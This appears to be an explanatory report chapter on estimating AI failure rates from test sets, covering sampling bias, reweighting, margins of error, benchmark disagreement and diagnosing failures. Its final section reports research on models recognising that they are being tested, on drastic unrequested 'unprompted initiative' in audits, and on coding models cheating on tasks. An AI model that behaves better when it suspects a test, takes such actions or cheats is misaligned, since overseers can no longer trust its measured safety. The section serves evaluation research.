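A team that agrees to act when its chatbot gets more than 5% of questions wrong also has to decide which questions to count. The same model can have very different failure rates on two sets that represent the same concept, because people gathered the examples differently.

### Four sets of political comments

Suresh and colleagues built four sets of political comments, which r/funny bans, and specified that the model should flag every one.

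They made the first two sets with CheckList's templates. They listed politicians and had a language model suggest words to complete sentences such as "{political_figure} is a {mask}", then did the same for political groups and issues. The other two sets were r/funny comments they had collected, one with Errudite's filter on politicians' names and one with Kaleidoscope's search.

| Set | Examples | Failure rate |
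|---|---|---|
| CheckList, politicians | 30,600 | 99% |
| CheckList, groups and issues | 8,800 | 86% |
| Errudite | 124 | 80% |
| Kaleidoscope | 272 | 66% |

Both models in the study look only for toxic or offensive language, so they flag a political comment only if it is also rude. The four failure rates therefore probably reflect how rude the comments in each set were, more than how well the models recognise political comments.

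Suresh and colleagues think the 66% failure rate best reflects what r/funny should expect, because the Kaleidoscope examples are real and varied. They suggest that political comments there may often be aggressive, which the templates didn't capture. This is a good argument against the templates, but Errudite's 124 examples were also real comments, and the failure rate on them was 14 points higher. Some of those comments didn't belong, such as the one about Donald Trump having a cameo. Even if the model never flagged an irrelevant comment, though, about 41% of the Errudite set would have to be irrelevant to explain the whole gap. The filter probably also found milder political comments.

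The researchers also chose the Kaleidoscope examples by hand, seeding the set with only some of the comments that their first search returned. While building it, they started a separate set for "detailed political issue discussions". If they left those discussions out of the main set, the remaining comments would be ruder on average, and the model would flag more of them.

The data was also unlike r/funny. Moderators had removed a third of the comments in each Kaleidoscope dataset. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) reports roughly 2.8 million removed comments and 252.6 million that stayed up across about 100 large subreddits. The ratio of removed comments to remaining ones was therefore about 45 times as high in the Kaleidoscope data as on those subreddits.

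That could put the true failure rate well above Errudite's 66%. Suppose half of the 272 political comments were removed ones, and the model flags 60% of those and 8% of the rest. It then flags 34% of the set, which gives the 66% failure rate. With 45 remaining comments for every removed one, it would flag only about 9%, and the failure rate would be about 91%.

A fairer test would sample r/funny comments at random, have people mark the political ones, and run the model on those. If 2% of comments were political, people would have to read about 13,600 to find 272.

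### Templates that found almost nothing

Templates gave the highest failure rates in r/funny, but they can also give very low ones. Ribeiro and colleagues found that Microsoft's sentiment classifier failed on only 4% of CheckList's short sentences with clearly positive or negative adjectives, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary". It failed on 0% of the negated positive statements in another test.

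In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study, AdaTest users found many failures on the same two topics. The classifier rated "Everything was freaking sensational" as negative and "I didn't think the food was that good" as positive. It rated "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the writer added "I am sure I can find a better place".

The CheckList results already gave a hint of this. Another template for negated praise put a neutral phrase in the middle, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The classifier failed on 98.4% of these sentences. Its failure rate on negated praise was therefore 0% or 98.4%, depending on the template.

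The 4% could still be right for ordinary praise despite the AdaTest results. A classifier that misreads 4% of such sentences will fail on about 40 out of 1,000, so people using a tool that looks for failures could find plenty even if failures are uncommon. The study counted failures found per minute, which measures how quickly people find them and can't be converted into a failure rate.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

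AdaTest is a tool for discovering failures so that people can fix them. Deciding whether to use a model also requires an estimate of how prevalent failures are in the *deployment distribution*, the mix of inputs the model will receive in actual use.

A set that somebody searched for failures can't provide that estimate. Let r be the true failure rate, and suppose the search is k times as likely to pick up an example if the model fails on it. Then

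observed failure rate = k·r / (k·r + 1 − r)

The observed rate is about a third if r is 1% and k is 50, or if r is 10% and k is 4.5. The tester can't tell these cases apart from the result and has no good way to work out k, which depends on the tool, the topic and how persistent the person was.

AI companies sometimes point this out about their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes test examples chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a safety report on that model, repeats the warning for a benchmark built around cases that existing models handled badly. Hard cases help measure further progress now that the company's older tests have become too easy, but a 10% error rate on them doesn't mean that 10% of ordinary answers are bad.

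Park and colleagues show how to estimate prevalence without reading everything. They estimated how many of the comments still visible on Reddit broke norms shared by most large subreddits. Most comments break none, so labelling random ones would have wasted a lot of effort. Instead, they used classifiers to flag possible violations among 5,000 random comments from each of 97 subreddits. People then checked a random sample of the flagged comments, and one of the researchers checked some that the classifiers hadn't flagged.

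In one run of their calculation for r/videos, the classifiers flagged 25% of the comments. About 20% of the flagged comments were real violations, as were about 1% of the others. The estimate for the whole subreddit is

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%

Reading only the flagged comments would have given an estimate of 20%. The method works because the researchers knew how large each group was and sampled randomly from it. Across all 97 subreddits, they estimated that about 6% of comments broke the norms in 2016–17 and about 4% in late 2020.

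A moderator can use the same approach to collect xenophobic attacks, provided they also check a sample of what the search left out. They can then run the target model on the attacks they find, giving each group its proper weight. To estimate how many attacks will get through, they need to know how common they are. If attacks make up 0.5% of comments and the model misses 25% of them, it will miss about 1.25 attacks per 1,000 comments.

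### Reweighting a set

When a set has the wrong mix of subtypes, the tester can sometimes correct the failure rate afterwards. Suppose a model misses 60% of disguised racist comments and 10% of open ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, the failure rate is 35%. If only 10% of the racist comments in the community are disguised, the rate there is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

In a community where 90% are disguised, it would be 55%. The general formula is

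rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each w is a subtype's share of the concept in actual use and each f is the model's failure rate on that subtype. To estimate the shares, a moderator can label a random sample of racist comments as open or disguised. This doesn't require running the model, so the same shares will work for every model the community considers, at least until people start posting differently.

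Reweighting can't correct for a subtype missing from the set. If insults about people's accents make up 20% of the racist comments and the set has none, the 15% failure rate applies only to the other 80%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 12%, if the model catches every accent insult, to 32%, if it misses them all. The examples within each subtype also have to be typical. If the tester collected the disguised comments by looking for ones the model missed, the 60% is too high, and reweighting can't correct it.

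### How exact is 34.2%?

In Suresh and colleagues' example, the model flagged 34.2% of the 187 comments in the "insulting mods" set, or 64 comments, so it failed on 65.8%. If the 187 were independent random draws, the usual 95% margin of error would be

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.342 and n = 187, this comes to about 7 percentage points, so the failure rate would be between 59% and 73%.

But Kaleidoscope's users typically added comments in groups, often a whole cluster at a time. A model that misses one complaint about censorship will probably miss others like it, so ten similar complaints tell the tester less than ten unrelated comments. To allow for this, the tester can multiply the margin by

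√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of comments in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. ρ is 0 if comments in the same group are no more likely than others to get the same result, and 1 if they always do. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows to about 13 points, and the range becomes 53% to 79%. The 187 comments then give about as much information as 51 independent ones.

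Taking more comments from the same clusters hardly improves the estimate. If the correlation within clusters is 0.3, 200 comments from 20 equal clusters give as much information as about 54 independent comments, but 200 from four equal clusters give only as much as 13. A tester with time to read 50 more comments will therefore learn more by taking them from new clusters.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, which testers can avoid by using a *bootstrap*. They draw clusters at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have as many as the set contains. They calculate the failure rate, repeat the process 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This needs a reasonable number of clusters, and four would be too few. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate bootstrap, because their estimates depended on which comments they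 had sampled, which ones the classifiers flagged and which ones people confirmed.

All these margins account only for chance in which examples were sampled. By the simple formula, the CheckList set with 30,600 examples has a margin of about 0.1 points, yet its 99% failure rate is 33 points above Kaleidoscope's. Generating another 30,000 sentences from the same templates would shrink the margin further but would not bring the result any closer to what happens in r/funny.

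### No failures in 100 cases

The simple formula fails when the model passes every test, because it gives a margin of error of zero. If the true failure rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 random examples is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. A perfect score on 100 examples is therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

If a model fails on none of the examples, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of examples. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 random examples without a failure. Grouped examples raise the limit. If 100 examples come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they count as about 27 independent examples, and the limit rises from about 3% to roughly 11%.

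The calculation also assumes that the examples are random, but template sentences aren't. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers on sentences of the form "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}", such as "I am a black woman". The classifiers passed every one, but the researchers warned that this didn't make them fair. When Ribeiro and Lundberg used these sentences to start a search in AdaTest, the first round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's classifier rated as negative. A classifier could pass even 10,000 sentences made from the original word lists and still fail on that one.

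### Sets that rank models differently

Concept sets that are meant to measure the same thing often rank models differently. The choice of set can therefore matter even to somebody who only wants to know which of two models is better and doesn't care whether the failure rate is 66% or 80%.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compared 18 tests of whether language models can understand new combinations of familiar words. It ranked six kinds of model on each test and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests scored above 0.7. Rankings from tests written by people agreed with one another much better (0.54 on average) than rankings from tests generated by rules (0.22), and agreement between the two kinds was lowest (0.19). Using the same source of data mattered more for agreement than defining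 the ability in the same way. The study used only six models, all now old, and one swap in a ranking could change a score noticeably, but newer studies with more models have found similar problems.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 models on five benchmarks for harmful answers, all based on AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has its own prompts and its own scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and cutoff. All five scorers rated every answer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers gave that rating to between 12% and 45% of the same answers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer apparently counts almost any answer as a failure.

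For eight of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts did. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84) but much less so on hate, harassment and violence (0.39). People who build tests for these harms evidently disagree about what to count, which is a problem for a moderator who wants to test for xenophobic attacks.

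*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. In tests of bias, a model's rank on one benchmark's gender questions was closer to its rank on that benchmark's race questions than to its rank on another benchmark's gender questions.

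Disagreement between two tests doesn't necessarily make either one bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several parts, which needn't go together. One set of xenophobic attacks might consist mostly of slurs and another mostly of polite arguments for deportation, and a model could easily be good at catching one and poor at catching the other.

This can happen even when the examples have similar subject matter. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieved examples relevant to particular uses and checked whether they ranked models in the same order as the original benchmarks. The rankings agreed for some uses but diverged sharply for others, with some reversals. Concept sets grown by searching for similar comments could have the same problem.

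A practical check is to have two people separately build sets for the same concept, then score the models on both sets in the same way. If the same model does better on both, choosing it is safer. If not, the examples on which the models differ should help show which set is closer to what the community cares about.

### Combining real and written prompts

A tester who wants both to discover failures and to estimate how common they are can include different kinds of examples for each purpose. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The design was first used to test how models handle news and politics.

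The prompts come from three sources. Some are real questions from places such as forums and social media, kept largely as people wrote them. Experts write others to probe situations that ordinary questions rarely cover. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and provide matched pairs, such as a left-wing and a right-wing version of the same question. The company aims to keep about 65% of the prompts the same between rounds of testing so that it can compare results over time, and it updates the rest as the news changes. It fixes the core set before each run and keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to them.

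Goldfarb and colleagues say that the two aims conflict, because a set that mirrors real users may contain too few high-risk prompts to support firm conclusions. The simplest solution is to report the failure rate for each source separately. Suppose a model fails on 4% of 100 real prompts, 30% of 100 expert prompts and 20% of 100 synthetic ones. The combined rate is 18%, but it would change if the company added more expert prompts. Only the 4% comes close to estimating how often users will see a bad answer, and only if the forum questions resemble what people ask the model.

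A company with its own users can get closer to the failure rate in real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, keeps the earlier messages and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The researchers count how often a problem occurs to predict its rate after release, then check the prediction against real use. One weakness is that the earlier replies came from an older model, and users might have written different messages to the new one.

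Outsiders don't have those conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI tried the same kind of prediction with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, its estimates of how often undesirable behaviour occurred were off by a factor of about three on average. With an error of that size, the true rate behind a predicted 5% could be anywhere from under 2% to 15%. Such estimates can distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but a team that has promised to act at 5% would still have to measure the rate in its own product.

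## Failures the tests miss and causes they cannot identify

A team whose chatbot gets 40% of questions about parental leave wrong still has to work out why. Somebody will read the wrong answers, notice that many mention adoption, and conclude that the chatbot can't handle adoption leave. If the real cause is something else, the team may spend weeks fixing the wrong thing.

### Guessing why a set fails

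In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people get this kind of guess right. They trained an image model to recognise everyday objects and chose five: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they put together groups of photos the model often got wrong. Some groups came from the slice discovery methods Domino and PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's failures.

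Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of the 60 groups, without knowing how the researchers had produced them. For each group, they saw 20 photos with the failures marked and described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers then looked for photos that matched each description and checked up to 40 by hand. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct.

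| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant. Domino did much better here than in Gao and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and standards, but it probably helped that people wrote the descriptions this time.

A description that fitted its group well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for Domino and PlaneSpot. This makes sense because these methods look for failures. If a dataset has 200 photos of broccoli on pizza and the model misses 60 of them, a method could return 20 of these photos, almost all of them missed. The description "broccoli on pizza" would fit the group perfectly, but the model would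 miss only 30% of such photos, which may be no worse than how often it misses broccoli in other photos.

Three people described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Several descriptions can be right at once, since broccoli on pizza also tends to be in small pieces and covered in cheese. Even with a correct description, the team therefore knows where the model fails but not whether the cause is the pizza, the size of the pieces or the cheese.

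### Checking a guess on fresh examples

A tester can treat a guess as a prediction and check it on new examples, including some that don't match the description. People easily forget the second kind. Suppose a model misses 30 insults in a set of 100, and 24 of the 30 are long. The tester may conclude that the model has trouble with long insults, but the full set could look like this:

| | Insults | Missed | Failure rate |
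|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Short | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Length makes no difference here. Most of the missed insults are long only because most of the insults are long.

The examples should be new because anyone who looks for a common feature in 30 failures will probably find one. A moderator could collect 50 new insults with the suspected feature and 50 without it, choosing them before seeing the model's outputs. Johnson and colleagues took their photos from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so photos from outside it would have been a stricter test. They also accepted as few as 15 photos per description. If a model recognises 70% of all photos of an object, about one in 20 random groups of 15 would by chance score low enough to count as a failure.

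To get closer to the cause, the team should choose examples that separate the possible explanations. The chatbot may fail on adoption questions because the answers are spread over two sections of the leave policy. The team could ask adoption questions that need only one section, and questions about other kinds of leave that need two. If the chatbot gets 10% of the adoption questions wrong and 60% of the others, adoption isn't the main problem.

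Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking a guess retrieve examples similar to the ones that suggested it. They propose that tools also look for examples that contradict the guess. A moderator who suspects that the model misses long insults can do this by hand by searching for long insults it caught.

### Concepts nobody thought of

A team can investigate a failing set only if someone has built it. If r/TIFU's moderators hadn't thought of fake callouts, the model could have missed every one without affecting their test results.

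*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) argues that testers tend to stay close to problems they have already found. Someone who discovers that a model misses certain racist comments will try more racist comments and may never consider misinformation. The paper presents Weaver, a tool that suggests concepts to test.

The user gives Weaver a starting concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver asks a language model for related concepts using 25 kinds of relation, for example types of online toxicity or ways in which people carry it out. One answer is "spreading misinformation". Weaver then asks the same questions about each answer, which produces a tree of concepts too large to read in full. It initially shows about ten, looking for the group with the highest value of

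total distance between the concepts + α × total relevance

The first part favours variety because it uses the distances between the concepts' embeddings. To measure relevance, Weaver uses a small language model to score how natural the sentence "[concept] often occurs in the context of [starting concept]" is. The weight α sets the balance between variety and relevance. The user can then explore any branch, add their own concepts and write tests with AdaTest's help.

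In the user study, 20 graduate students tested how well ChatGPT judged a text's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each person used Weaver for one topic and a version without suggestions for the other. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts, and those concepts covered 47.7% more distinct areas. But they found an average of about 11 failures in 25 minutes with both versions. Yang and colleagues expect Weaver's users to find more failures in longer sessions, when testers without suggestions run out of ideas. This is plausible, but the sessions were too short to test it.

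The researchers also compared Weaver's trees with existing lists of concepts for four tasks and found that the trees covered 91% of the concepts. For two of the tasks, the lists came from study participants working without Weaver. The result shows that a language model can suggest most of the concepts people think of, but it doesn't measure how many concepts both the people and the model missed.

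Some of the missing concepts were combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. A list of average length had 144 concepts, which make 10,296 possible pairs, so a team can test only a small share and has to judge which ones matter.

Suggestions can also draw attention away from other ideas. Participants explored violence much more often with Weaver but rarely explored science and technology, which came up more when they worked without it. A team can reduce this effect by writing its own list before looking at the suggestions. The starting concept also affects how useful the suggestions are. A practitioner building a tool to explain code got generic suggestions from "reasons why people look for code summary", and much more useful ones from asking about the difficulties novices have with data visualisation code.

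More seriously, the model suggesting concepts may have the same blind spots as the target model. In the Weaver study, both came from OpenAI. If neither model can recognise a new coded insult, the target will miss it and the other model won't suggest testing for it. Specialised or confidential subjects carry a similar risk.

Asking another company's model to suggest concepts may not be enough, because it may miss the same ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic easy questions in groups of four close variants. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on variants at random. This evidence is indirect, because the models were answering questions rather than suggesting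 concepts, but it is a good reason to keep collecting concepts from moderators, complaints and randomly chosen logs as well.

### From some examples to the whole concept

Testing a concept may miss cases the model can't handle. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, argue that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. Someone who understands barriers can see what a fence has in common with an entrance exam or an import tariff. An AI system that recognises one instance of a concept may have found a shortcut that works only on some instances, though people tend to assume it will recognise others too.

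The researchers tested two programs on RAVEN, a set of puzzles in which the solver picks the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Both programs had done fairly well on ordinary test puzzles. They then wrote new puzzles about two ideas from the programs' training: sameness, where a feature stays constant, and progression, where a feature increases or decreases.

| Program | Ordinary puzzles | Sameness | Progression |
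|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

In the examples shown, SCL could follow an increase in a shape's size or number of sides, but not an increase in the number of shapes.

Their other case study used ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They tested a program that had solved puzzles about "top and bottom" and "boundary" on new puzzles they wrote about both ideas. It solved four of the 14 new "top and bottom" puzzles and one of the 12 new "boundary" puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell present these results only as an illustration. They believed people would find the new puzzles easy but hadn't yet tested this, so some of the drop in either study may have come from harder puzzles.

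Later models do much better on such puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on ConceptARC, which has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts. o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text, while people solved 73%. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. When o3 could run code, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended. The same was true of about 7% of people's correct answers, although nearly a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

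In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, but it could easily fail if somebody numbered the colours differently.

Accuracy can also understate how well a model grasps concepts. o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles when it received them as pictures, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. A tester who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that o3 hadn't grasped the concepts, when part of the problem was applying them.

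A correct definition isn't reliable evidence that a model can apply a concept, either. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, though, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of the concept, and misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown. A chatbot might likewise define "fake callout" perfectly and still miss many fake callouts.

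Those models are now old, but Kelly and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the newest ones. One of their questions asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. Each question had four variants, which differed in details such as names, word order or layout. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer to all four variants on four tries each, the average fell to 85.8%.

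Some of that drop occurs simply because a model has more chances to fail. But a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, and the 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. They failed only 11 of 324 attempts at the other three variants, so a tester who used only those three would have seen almost no problem. The benchmark probably exaggerates how often this happens, since the researchers kept only variants that at least one model had failed during development.

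A failure rate is still useful because, as Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a score on a random sample predicts the score on more questions of the same kind. If a model flags 90% of a random sample of a community's xenophobic comments, it should flag about 90% of next month's too, whether or not it understands xenophobia, as long as people keep posting similar things. The prediction becomes unreliable when people start using new slang or another community adopts the model. For important cases, a tester can write several close variants of each example and report how many of these groups the model gets entirely right.

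### Comments without their conversation

A test can also use the right examples but present them differently from how the model will receive them. To avoid this mismatch, Suresh and colleagues left out the surrounding conversation, which their two target models would not receive.

For those models, the scores reflect actual use in this respect, but they wouldn't apply to a newer model that reads the whole thread. Such a model could do much better, because "You should try it" is diet advice under a post about fasting and harmless under a restaurant review. It could also do worse, for instance by flagging a polite reply because the comment above it is hateful.

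A moderator can run the set with and without the thread. If a model flags 65 of 100 fake callouts when they are shown alone and 80 when they are shown with the thread, 80% is the relevant figure for a system that will have the thread. The moderator should also compare results on harmless comments, in case the extra context leads to more false alarms. For a chatbot, the missing context may be its system prompt, its documents or the user's earlier messages.

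### Models that recognise a test

Some of the models tested with Bloom wrote that they seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves better when it notices it is being tested, the measured failure rate will be too low.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones. Recognising a test when asked doesn't establish that a model would consider whether it was being tested unprompted, or that it would act differently.

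The evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which changing how strongly a model registered that it was in a test affected its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another experiment it cites, adding or removing written suspicions of being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also finds that recognising a test and behaving differently don't always go together. It reasonably warns that safety scores may be optimistic upper bounds, though Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

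*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes to Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, acts out scenarios with the target model. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's messages and flags any that seem implausible for rewriting. The developers also edited the scenarios by hand, adding background details and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. They tried to remove only avoidable clues that a scenario was a test, such as inconsistent tool results, because some suspicious features, like giving the model unusual authority, are part of what the scenario tests.

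On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the score for awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3% in relative terms, so a score of 0.30 would fall to about 0.16. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the edited scenarios alone by 21.7%.

The score depends on what the target model writes. Under the judging instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the score is 10 out of 10 when the model states that it is in a safety test and explains how it knows. A model that suspects a test but doesn't mention it could get a low score. Anthropic expected the changes to reduce unspoken suspicion too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

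For most models, rates of bad behaviour stayed broadly similar after the changes. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier scores, though unspoken suspicion could have affected both versions. The exception was "unprompted initiative", where a model takes drastic action that nobody requested. This became less common in several models, apparently because some of them no longer noticed the opportunity. Suppose a model notices the opportunity in all 100 conversations and behaves badly in 10. If it notices the opportunity in only 60 of the new conversations and behaves badly in 6, the rate among those 60 is still 10%. A tester should therefore check how often the model noticed the opportunity before treating a lower rate as an improvement.

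A team testing its own product can also use the product's real instructions, tools and files. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor such materials to test whether coding models cheat on their tasks. A measure of how well the test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. The result gives no sign that the less realistic tests had hidden a lot of cheating, though it doesn't prove that the cheating rates were equal.
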